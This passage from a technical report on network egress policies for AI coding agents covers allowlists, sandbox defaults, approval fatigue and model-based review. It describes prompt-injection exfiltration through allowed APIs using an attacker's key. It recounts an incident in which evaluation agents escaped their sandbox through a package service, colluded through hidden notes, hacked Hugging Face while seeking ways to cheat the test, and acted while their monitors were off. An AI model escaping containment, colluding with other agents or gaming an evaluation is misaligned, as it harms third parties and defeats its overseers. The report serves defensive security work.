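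The example Cilium policy lets the agent look up any domain name, which seems to leave open the DNS leak that Mikhalev found. Cilium's rules also let an operator limit lookups to the names the agent needs, which could close most of the leak.

The work required depends on the cloud provider, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*:

- Google's service has its own type of hostname policy, which requires a particular version of Google's networking layer and handles at most 50 addresses per name.
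- Microsoft's service offers hostname filtering as a paid add-on, and Microsoft notes that performance may fall above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod.
- Amazon's standard network policies don't support hostnames, so operators have to install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy.

All three providers also offer private connections to their AI model services, so the allowlist can use a private address instead of a public one. The paper gives no measurements of how well the whole design stops attacks or how much it slows agents down.

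Another approach is to set a broad network policy and filter individual requests separately. LangWatch, which makes tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, keeps outside web access off by default in its Kubernetes setup for a coding agent. When an operator turns it on so the agent can use Git and npm, the network policy allows port 443 to any public address, and a separate adapter limits requests to allowed destinations. This works without hostname support in Kubernetes, but a program that bypassed the adapter could reach any public address on port 443.

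### Policies that fail silently

A system sometimes accepts a reasonable policy without enforcing it. In Kubernetes, this happens if the cluster's networking software doesn't support network policies. Kubernetes stores and lists the policy, but nothing blocks the traffic.

The best-tested examples involve systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems. Its `IPAddressDeny=` setting should block chosen addresses, and its `PrivateNetwork=` setting should leave a service with only a local interface, as Linux Audit's *PrivateNetwork setting* explains. In *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, Bartlett (2026) tried both settings on a test agent running as a user service, which ordinary users can start without administrator rights. The agent could still reach the internet in both cases, and only one setting left a message in the log.

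The problem with `IPAddressDeny=` was already public in 2022. Farblos (2022), in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes*, reported that when a command ran with this setting and administrator approval, none of its three test packets received a reply. When the same command ran with the same setting as an ordinary user, the first packet received a reply in about 30 milliseconds.

Lennart Poettering, systemd's lead developer, explained why the next day in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes* (2022). The setting depends on a kernel feature that Linux reserves for privileged processes. He added that most of systemd's sandboxing settings "degrade gracefully" when the kernel feature they need is unavailable. systemd's developers generally care more that the same service file works on many systems than that every restriction applies. This makes sense for an ordinary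 service that has sandboxing as an extra precaution, but it's dangerous when nothing else blocks an agent's access to the internet. `PrivateNetwork=` depends on a different kernel feature, but the same preference for starting the service anyway probably explains its failure too.

A silent failure can also be safe. Version 1.0 of agent-sandbox was supposed to filter traffic, but by default it fell back to cutting off the network completely, without telling the user. No data could leave, even though the filter did nothing. Software that can't apply a restriction should preferably refuse to start or cut off access, and it should report what happened.

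Default settings can also be misleading. When OpenShell inspects full requests, it starts in audit mode, which logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to check that the rules are correct, but an operator who allows only reading from GitHub has to switch to enforcement before OpenShell blocks any writing. An empty allowlist blocks every outside destination in the Codex proxy, but in ccvm it is the default and leaves the network open.

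Firewall rules may also disappear when a virtual machine restarts, as INNOQ's did. The developer wrote a small service to reload them after Docker starts, and made the command prompt flash a warning if loading fails. A colleague suggested cutting off the network in that case, which would have been safer. The developer tried this, but it made the virtual machine unusable because the developer's only connection to it also used the network.

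### Checks to run on a real setup

An administrator can find most of these failures with a few simple tests. The tests have to run inside the workspace, under the same account as the agent's commands, because the rules may treat another account differently. The `codex sandbox` command runs any command under Codex's restrictions.

1. **Connect to an allowed destination through the proxy.** This should succeed. If it fails, the network may simply be down, and the failures in the other tests prove nothing.
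2. **Connect to an unlisted public site through the proxy.** This should fail, and the refusal should appear in the log.
3. **Remove the proxy settings and try a direct connection.** This should fail for allowed and unlisted sites, by name and by numerical address. Test both versions of the Internet Protocol, IPv4 and IPv6, because a rule written for one may not cover the other.
4. **Look up an unlisted public name.** This should fail with the workspace's normal DNS server and with a public one. If it succeeds, data may be able to leave through DNS.
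5. **Connect to a private address that the agent doesn't need.** On a cloud server, include the metadata service. These connections should fail both directly and through the proxy.
6. **Try to change the firewall rules or stop the proxy.** The agent's account shouldn't have permission to do either.
7. **Restart the machine and repeat the tests.** It's also worth repeating them after any update to the sandbox or the networking software.

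If the product has an audit mode, the operator can test whether forbidden connections are blocked only after turning on enforcement. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, recommends that operators of agents on Microsoft's Foundry service first observe the agents' calls in audit mode, then switch to enforcement and check both allowed and denied destinations.

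It also helps to confirm that a test can detect the problem it is meant for. Mikhalev deliberately left the DNS firewall off during the first run, and the lookup test correctly reported a leak. He also paired each test for a blocked connection with a test for one that should work. An administrator can do the same in a workspace that contains no private code or keys.

These tests can still miss side effects outside the workspace. One of Bartlett's firewall rules blocked the agent correctly and passed every test, but it also dropped the final packets of other users' connections, because Linux doesn't assign those packets to any user. The rule ran on his desktop for about six hours before he found the problem in the kernel log.

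## What do agent products allow by default, and how are exceptions granted?

An agent product's default network policy matters because many users probably never change it. Some products block network access by default, and others allow it. The way a product grants exceptions also matters, because an agent with no network access can't do much work.

### Defaults in 2026

The table below compares OpenAI's Codex on a user's machine, Codex in the cloud, Anthropic's Claude Code, and three general sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes run coding agents in isolation on the user's computer. Vercel Sandbox and Azure's sandboxes run code in their providers' clouds. The entries come from OpenAI's Codex documentation, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Docker's *Policies*, a Vercel announcement, and Microsoft's *Control egress*. Vendors change these settings often, so each row has a date.

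| Product | As of | Network at the start | Already allowed | What the policy leaves out | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's machine | May 2026 | Off for commands | Web search through a cache | The web search tool, which has its own setting | The user, within an administrator's limits |
| Codex in the cloud | May 2026 | Open during setup, off once the agent starts | Nothing in the agent phase | Everything the setup scripts do | Whoever configures the environment |
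| Claude Code's command sandbox | December 2026 | The sandbox itself is off | No domains, once the user turns it on | File and web tools, extensions, and commands the user excludes | The user |
| Docker Sandboxes | May 2026 | The user picks Open, Balanced or Locked Down | Under Balanced: model providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services | What a site does with data once the policy allows the site | The user, unless the organisation sets the rules |
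| Vercel Sandbox | April 2026 | Open | Everything | Without a policy, everything. With one, traffic without TLS needs separate address rules | The developer's own program, even during a session |
| Azure's sandboxes | July 2026 | Depends on whether the operator sets Deny or Allow | Whatever the operator lists | All traffic, if the operator turns inspection off | Whoever manages the sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Anthropic has described the sandbox as denying network access by default, which applies only once it is on. Until then, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs, and commands otherwise run without it. Sandboxed commands can read most files on the machine by default, including those that hold login keys.

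The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit it. The list also doesn't limit MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent more tools) on the user's machine.

An agent product may send data separately from the commands the agent runs. Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance* describes tests of the Grok Build coding tool by the researcher Cereblab in July 2026. While the agent worked on a 12 GB repository, the tool uploaded the repository in the background, and about 5.1 GiB had left the machine when the researcher stopped recording. The upload included files the agent had been told not to read, because that instruction went to the model and a different part of the tool did the uploading. The researcher found that whole-repository uploads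 had stopped from 13 July. A network policy that covered only the agent's commands would have missed this traffic, but one around the whole workspace could have caught it if the tool ran inside the workspace and its storage address was not on the allowlist.

Vercel's open default avoids breaking programs that already depend on the network, but a developer who never sets a policy gets no protection. Azure's sandboxes can give less protection than a developer expects, because they support deny rules only under full traffic inspection. With partial inspection, most encrypted traffic passes through unchecked, and with inspection off, it bypasses the policy entirely.

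### Opening only part of the network

The bug-fixing agent needs packages, GitHub and its model provider, and it may also need to look up an error message on the web. Installing packages often requires connecting to the most destinations, so Codex in the cloud does this before the agent starts. Setup scripts run with full internet access, and the agent then works offline unless someone has enabled access for that environment. If the agent runs the script from the malicious bug report while offline, the script can't send the code anywhere.

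Vercel lets a program switch network policies within one session. In its example, the sandbox installs packages and downloads data over an open network, then runs the agent with access only to a gateway for AI models. The sandbox is next allowed to reach one storage address to upload the results, and then all access is cut off.

The main weakness of this arrangement is the setup phase. An infected package can run its code during installation, when the network is open and the project's files may already be present. If the agent edits the project's dependency list or install scripts, those edits may run with full network access at the next setup, so a reviewer should read them closely. The arrangement also prevents the agent from adding a package if it discovers the need during the job.

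A *package mirror* is an internal server that supplies packages. It makes the setup phase safer because the workspace doesn't need access to the public registry. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, reports that ChatGPT's code environment used something similar in January. Ordinary web requests from code failed, but the installers pip and npm could fetch packages through curated internal proxies. A separate tool could download files from some public addresses.

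Someone has to maintain the mirror, and a mirror that copies every new release will also copy infected ones. A company can wait a few days before accepting new releases, since others might find the infected ones first, but this also delays security fixes.

By default, Codex searches a cache of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. An attacker therefore can't give the agent instructions just by editing a page shortly before the agent reads it, and the page's owner doesn't receive a request from the agent. OpenAI warns that the cached text can still contain a prompt injection. Recent or private pages may also be missing from the cache. Codex switches to live results if the user gives it full access to the machine.

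Codex in the cloud can also limit requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally read from a site without changing anything. This would stop the script in the bug report, because it sends the code in a POST request. But a GET request can still carry data in its URL. The limit also blocks harmless tools that need POST. Git uses POST even to download a repository over HTTPS, so the limit would probably break the agent's normal way of fetching code.

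When an agent needs a site that nobody anticipated, the product can hold the request and ask the user. Claude Code's sandbox can do this for each new domain, and Codex asks before it runs a command that needs the network. The agent then has to wait for an answer, which may take hours if the user is away. Asking also weakens default-deny, because whether an unlisted connection is blocked now depends on how carefully someone reads the request.

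### How people respond to frequent prompts

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change, command and network request. Anthropic reports that users began to tire of this within weeks. Most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them, so the 93% approval rate from the first section does not prove carelessness. Surveys of developers give better evidence about whether users pay attention to the requests.

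*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more problems and see more prompts. Participants came mainly from LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general. But people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the figure seems more likely to be too low than too high.

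Even a careful reader may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. We can't estimate from these reports how often automatic approval causes harm, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

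Network requests have much the same problem. A prompt to allow `github.com` shows the name of a familiar site, but not which files the agent will send or whose account will receive them.

Some users avoid prompts by removing the restrictions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened with Codex inside OpenAI. Some users switched to Full Access mode, which turns off the sandbox. A "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Python can do nearly anything, including open network connections, so this rule exempts most of what an agent might do. One user had given standing approval to a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or prompts.

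A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts, because the agent doesn't need to ask about actions the sandbox already limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, though this seems plausible.

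Letting users write their own rules in advance may not work well either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than asking them to approve each action or having a model review it. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them. The participants' rules were about the consequences of actions, which are harder to write than a list of hostnames, but the result still suggests that someone with security experience should at least check the list.

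### Review by a second model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built systems in which another model answers some or all of the approval prompts. With Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, the agent keeps the same sandbox and network limits, but a separate agent approves or denies its requests to cross them. The reviewer considers the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

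Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewer instead approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The reviewer also misses some dangerous actions. In synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of the cases where an agent went further than the user wanted. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to steal secrets, upload data or run outside code, but 90.2% when the test also covered deletion and tampering. The developers say most of these extra misses were not serious. They also say testers misled the reviewer and Auto-review does not guarantee security.

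Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, reviews more of the agent's actions. It checks shell commands and web requests as well as attempts to leave a sandbox, but skips ordinary edits to project files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick filter examines each action and passes suspicious ones to a slower check that reasons about them. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes the reviewer less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or hidden text in a web page.

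The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The one-in-six miss rate in the first section is based on only 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, so the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

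Model review is a reasonable replacement for a tired human reviewer or for no review, but it protects less than refusing every unlisted domain. With a strict allowlist, an upload to an attacker's new domain always fails. If a reviewer can approve unlisted domains, some uploads will get through, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one to succeed. Codex also doesn't send its reviewer requests that the sandbox already allows, so the reviewer can't compensate for an allowlist that is too broad.

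### OpenAI's policy for its own developers

OpenAI (2026) described how it uses Codex internally in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published on 8 May. Its network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations without asking, blocks destinations that OpenAI has ruled out, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The published extract of the settings allows Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's own subdomains, and blocks the paste site pastebin.com.

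A strict default-deny policy would already refuse pastebin.com, so there would be little reason to block it by name. A denylist is useful when unfamiliar domains trigger a prompt for approval, because it stops a tired user or mistaken reviewer from approving domains that should stay blocked.

OpenAI sends eligible requests to Auto-review. When a user decides instead, they can approve one action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session. Exceptions that end with the session are safer than permanent ones, which can accumulate and be forgotten.

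Two parts of the published settings are looser than the summary suggests. One lets Codex contact services on the developer's machine, which is useful for testing a web application. The Codex documentation says the same setting also opens access to private network addresses more widely, and advises turning it on only if that is intended. The other is a set of rules that lets certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including commands that view GitHub pull requests and read Kubernetes cluster logs. These commands only read data, but logs can contain private information, and text in a pull request can contain a prompt injection.

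Administrators enforce the main limits through requirements that users can't override. Developers can run Codex in read-only mode or with write access to the workspace, but not with Full Access. This prevents frustrated users from turning off the sandbox, the problem that Trębacz and colleagues described. The requirements also restrict web search to cached results. OpenAI can vary the settings between teams, so it can accommodate a group with unusual needs without loosening the policy for everyone else.

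Docker offers a similar control. When an organisation manages the policy centrally, its rules replace the user's local ones, except for types of rule that an administrator has delegated. Roy and Narang argue for central rules because developers who configure agents separately will end up with different protections on each laptop. For Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic thinks administrators should set a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's approval, because the typical user can't judge a complicated shell command.

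Settings also need protection from the project the agent is working on. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code from an untrusted source before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from a repository's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads such settings. Codex makes a project's Codex settings folder read-only inside its sandbox, so an agent can't loosen the rules for its next session. Administrators can avoid both problems by keeping the policy outside the repository.

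### What the restrictions cost in lost work

Published figures are mostly counts of interruptions, which are easier to measure than failed tasks. In OpenAI's illustration, 7.2% of actions needed to leave the sandbox. These included simple Python scripts as well as network calls, so network restrictions alone would account for a smaller share. If a person had to approve each exit from the sandbox, an agent that takes several hundred actions in an afternoon could stop dozens of times, making long unattended jobs nearly impossible.

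Going by Anthropic's 0.4% figure, a model reviewer blocks roughly one in every 250 harmless actions. The agent usually tries another approach, but after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

Neither figure measures how much a strict allowlist reduces task success, because both systems approve nearly everything that reaches the reviewer. Neither company's account includes a direct test, which would mean running the same tasks with and without the allowlist and comparing how many succeed.

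Reports differ on how much work an allowlist takes to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring, but the INNOQ developer's short allowlist has rarely needed a change. This is probably because one developer's projects use the same few services for months, while a product with many users has to handle tools its makers don't know about.

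Preset lists save some of this effort. Codex in the cloud offers a "Common dependencies" list of about 70 domains for package managers, code hosts and similar services. Docker's Balanced policy has the same purpose. Because a preset has to work for projects in every programming language, it allows far more than any one project needs. The next section covers the risks of those extra destinations. In contrast, Docker's Locked Down option blocks even the model provider until the user allows it.

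### An allowlist for the bug-fixing agent

A company can build a shorter list by recording which destinations the agent tries to reach. Docker's log, for example, lists allowed and blocked hosts separately, with a count for each. Microsoft's audit log can also include the method and path of each request, which helps distinguish a download from an upload.

The company has to decide whether to let unlisted traffic through while it collects the log. Allowing it shows everything a job needs in one run, but also lets harmful traffic out. Blocking it is safer but slower, because a job may fail at the first missing destination, and the operator then has to add that entry and run the job again to find the next one. Microsoft suggests blocking everything at first and then allowing the smallest list of destinations that works. Roy took the same approach in a walkthrough for Docker and found that some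 of the blocked requests were *telemetry*, meaning usage reports that software sends to its maker. Allowing unlisted traffic is reasonable for a test project with no private code or real keys, but not for an agent that reads bug reports from strangers.

Suppose the company runs 20 ordinary jobs on a closed network, using bug reports its own staff wrote and package versions it already trusts. It then combines the log from those jobs with the log from the agent's first week of real work. The combined log might look like this, with `example` names standing for outside services.

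| Destination | What tried to reach it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | The agent program, in every job | Allow |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | npm, in every job | Allow, or replace with an internal mirror |
| `github.com` | Git, in every job | Allow, and limit to the company's repository if the proxy can inspect requests |
| `stats.example.net` | A build tool, in every job | Keep blocked, because the tests pass without it |
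| `files.example.org` | An installer for a test browser, in three jobs | Download the browser during setup |
| A domain registered that week | A script from a public bug report, in one job | Keep blocked and investigate |

The log records what programs tried to do, whether or not the task required it. The build tool connects to its maker's servers in every job, but nothing breaks when the connection fails. The test browser is needed, but the agent doesn't have to download it while working on a stranger's bug report.

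The last row shows why nobody should turn a log into a policy automatically. Approving every destination from that week would have added the attacker's domain to the allowlist. The next upload would have succeeded and been logged as permitted traffic, making the attack harder to find because security staff usually look at refusals first.

Request counts are not a reliable basis for approving hosts. A rule that approves any host after ten requests could have let through the Alibaba Cloud addresses that a Qwen model invented and kept trying. An infected package would contact the attacker's server in every job, so that traffic would look as routine as requests to npm.

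Past approvals are poor evidence of what a user wants to allow permanently. Salerno and colleagues studied permission decisions through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A product that permanently allows a domain after a user has approved it five times may be basing that rule on approvals the user gave carelessly.

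Each entry therefore needs a justification from outside the log. The approver should be able to name the program that makes the request, the step of the job that needs it, and the organisation that runs the destination. They should also check what else the destination would let an agent do. A useful test is to remove an entry and rerun the jobs to see whether anything needs it. If nothing does, the entry can stay out. The agent can suggest additions but shouldn't approve them, because text that misleads it into running a script could also mislead it into recommending the destination the script contacts.

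If the company later discovers an attack, it should treat every entry added since the attack began as suspect. The safest approach is to restore the last list from before the attack and justify each later addition again. The company should keep the log for the investigation, as it may be the only record of where the attacker tried to send the code.

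## What can still go wrong through an allowed destination?

Even a strict allowlist for the bug-fixing agent has to include GitHub, a package source and the model provider, and data can leave the workspace through any of them. An attacker with an account at one of these services can get the agent to send data to that account. An allowed service may also be able to reach destinations that the workspace can't, so an agent that takes control of the service gains that access.

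### Why a hostname does not identify a customer

A company that allows a hostname trusts the organisation that runs the service. But the service may store data for millions of customers, and a hostname filter often can't identify which customer a request concerns.

| Service | What identifies the customer | What a filter has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage with a hostname for each customer | The first part of the hostname | The exact hostname, without a wildcard |
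| Code host, such as GitHub | The owner and repository in the path, or sometimes only the access token | The path and token, after decryption |
| Package registry, such as npm | The package name and the publisher's token | Whether the request downloads or publishes |
| Model API | The API key | The key, after decryption |

*What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, gives examples of each problem except the last, which it covers in more general terms. Anyone with a free npm account can publish a package, so the registry that supplies the agent's dependencies can also receive the project's code. Anyone can also create a public repository on GitHub. A wildcard such as `*.amazonaws.com` covers storage in any AWS account, including one an attacker has just created.

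Limiting the agent to read requests helps with npm and GitHub but not with Google Docs, whose domain also hosts Google Forms. Opening a link to a form can send data to the form's owner. Before allowing a domain, PromptArmor suggests checking whether an outsider could get an address under it, use their own API key there, or receive submissions through it. If so, allowing the domain gives that outsider a way to receive data.

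Preset allowlists make this worse because they contain many shared services. The "Common dependencies" list for Codex in the cloud includes `azure.com`, where any Microsoft customer can rent a machine and choose its name. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) reported in May that a researcher had demonstrated exfiltration through that entry and that the attack still worked. Many users choose the preset, so attackers can prepare one attack for all of them. PromptArmor recommends a separate environment for each type of work, with its own short list.

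### An upload to somebody else's account

*Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, examined the network policy for code that Claude runs in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. The default setting, "package managers only", allowed a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own API. According to the post, that API can store files as well as run models, and it saves each file to the account whose key is sent with the request.

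A malicious document could therefore get Claude to upload a user's private data with the attacker's key. In the demonstration, the data came from one of the user's earlier conversations. Claude refused many versions of the attack, but the network policy offered no protection. Keeping the user's keys out of the workspace wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker supplied the key.

Embrace The Red reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its vulnerability reporting programme. On 30 October, it said that such reports were in scope and that it had closed this one by mistake.

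The same weakness appeared in Claude Cowork in January 2026. Willison (2026) describes how PromptArmor again used an attacker's key to upload files through Anthropic's API. This worked because allowing the API also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic later wrote that it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now considers each entry a "capability grant".

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that decrypts requests to Anthropic's API (the TLS interception described earlier) and passes only those that carry the session's own token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the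 proxy.

Anthropic describes this fix only for Cowork, and it isn't clear whether claude.ai has an equivalent. According to Anthropic's help pages, "Package managers only" is still the default on claude.ai for Team and Enterprise organisations. An organisation with sensitive data can turn network access off and use the packages already installed.

### Tying requests to the right account

Embrace The Red recommended that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A company that runs its own egress proxy can do something similar for several services, if those services support it.

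Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes one such system, available to Enterprise customers and organisations that use Anthropic's developer console. The customer's proxy adds a header to every request to Claude, listing the allowed organisations. Anthropic then refuses requests from accounts outside those organisations. The check covers API keys as well as ordinary logins, so it should stop an upload that uses an attacker's key.

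The proxy has to decrypt traffic to add the header. Anthropic tells administrators to overwrite the header on every request instead of adding it only when it's missing. Otherwise, a malicious program in the workspace could presumably send its own header listing the attacker's organisation. The restriction doesn't apply to traffic that avoids the proxy, as Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions* explains for the government version of Claude.

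OpenAI has a similar header for ChatGPT. Its *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* says the header limits which workspaces users can log in to, which is narrower than a check on every API key. Microsoft's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub among the services that support such headers. For a service without one, the proxy itself can check the credential or replace it with the company's own.

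Account checks don't limit what the agent does with the right account. The bug-fixing agent could still post private code in a public comment under the company's name. The company can reduce this risk by also restricting HTTP methods and URL paths. The agent needs to download from npm but not publish there, and it needs to push to one GitHub repository but not create new ones. It probably needs the model provider's API only to generate text, so the proxy could block file uploads to any account there.

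### The package service in OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation gained internet access through flaws in the one package service they could reach. Without being told to, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation, ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities.

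According to OpenAI (2026), whose first disclosure appeared on 21 July, the network policy gave the agents no direct internet access and allowed them to use the network only to install packages. They did this through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran inside its research environment. This is the package mirror arrangement from the previous section, which OpenAI chose for reliability as well as security.

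The allowlist included Artifactory so that agents could download packages. But Artifactory needed internet access to fetch those packages, and its access extended well beyond package registries. The policy also let agents send it requests unrelated to installing packages. Agents therefore had a possible route to the internet, and they could exchange messages by leaving data in Artifactory for other agents to find.

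OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, says that many workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design, which agents used to install packages. OpenAI doesn't explain why it used a single credential, but giving thousands of short-lived containers the same read access is simpler than managing a separate credential for each. The risk would have seemed small, because the packages weren't secret and the credential wasn't supposed to give anyone control of the service.

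Agents that were supposed to work separately used the shared credential to leave notes for each other, which required no vulnerability. In June, agents also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn this ordinary credential into administrator access. Sharing the credential probably made the activity harder to trace too, because requests made with it don't identify the workload that sent them.

Some other workloads could read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled. In May, agents in one of these workloads found Hugging Face tokens that other people had exposed in public. Working through the cache, they used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, and then a small program there that relayed further requests. This episode combines both weaknesses, because the agents wrote to other people's accounts on a service they could reach, and the program they put there gave them a new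 route to the rest of the internet. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July break-in.

### Two months of warning signs

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
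| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is misusing Artifactory. On-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity takes Artifactory down. OpenAI discovers that someone has administrator access, rebuilds the service, removes the shared credential and blocks the vulnerable paths |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
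| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, which connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's monitoring produced useful alerts, but people who saw part of the problem didn't stop the evaluations or pass on what they knew. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that agents had been communicating through Artifactory, although another team had seen this in May. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it learned that its own agents were probably responsible.

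The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator access to a connected cluster, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private evaluation data into public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and found the company's published software packages clean.

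The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says they only read data in two of these accounts, and used the other two to relay traffic and store data. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 secrets from a central store. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most companies don't run nearly this many agents on deliberately difficult hacking tasks.

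OpenAI had also turned off some of the protections that its customers get. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity. The agents also lacked the production system prompts and Auto-review. The main model was a research prototype trained to be highly persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was involved too.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports later tests in which the production prompt and surrounding software reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. The company's monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, were also not running during the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests itself,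 after it knew what to look for. They suggest that an ordinary coding agent is much less likely to behave this way, but the network policy should hold even when the other protections are off.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and initially denied all outbound network access from the affected research environment. It later removed Artifactory from that environment.

The longer-term plan in OpenAI's technical report starts with limiting outbound network access to a small set of approved destinations, which the company is now doing. It now counts indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links as outbound access. High-risk workloads can't access the internet directly or indirectly, except through a cached web service when a task needs it. Separate firewalls and gateways enforce these rules, with further controls to stop a workload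 or a compromised service from changing its own limits.

High-risk code must also run in virtual machines, with network controls at both the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach. It is also adding tripwires and monitoring for unusual data transfers, and plans to test the barriers regularly with its own models.

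OpenAI is also building tools that can stop all evaluations of a given type, and writing rules on who must act when there are signs of misconduct. Severe alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they're expected to pause the work. Under this rule, someone would probably have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. The plan also includes training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents.

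These changes have slowed research. When OpenAI published the plan in August, some workloads were only beginning to resume, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The plan includes little detail about how workloads will identify themselves to the services they share.

### How to narrow an allowed service

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) analysed the incident on 12 August. GitLab, which makes software development tools, argues that a workload can gain the network access of any allowed service it manages to take over. It gives four recommendations for companies that run untrusted code with a package service:

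1. **Block routes that a package installer never uses.** An installer downloads files, so it has no need for the service's administration pages or the function that renews access tokens. This addresses the administrator access that agents gained in June. OpenAI blocked the relevant routes on 5–6 July, but the agents got out again on 8 July through a different flaw.
2. **Restrict what the package service can reach.** It should connect only to the registries it serves. This addresses the escape itself, in both May and July, and it works even if nobody knows about the flaw.
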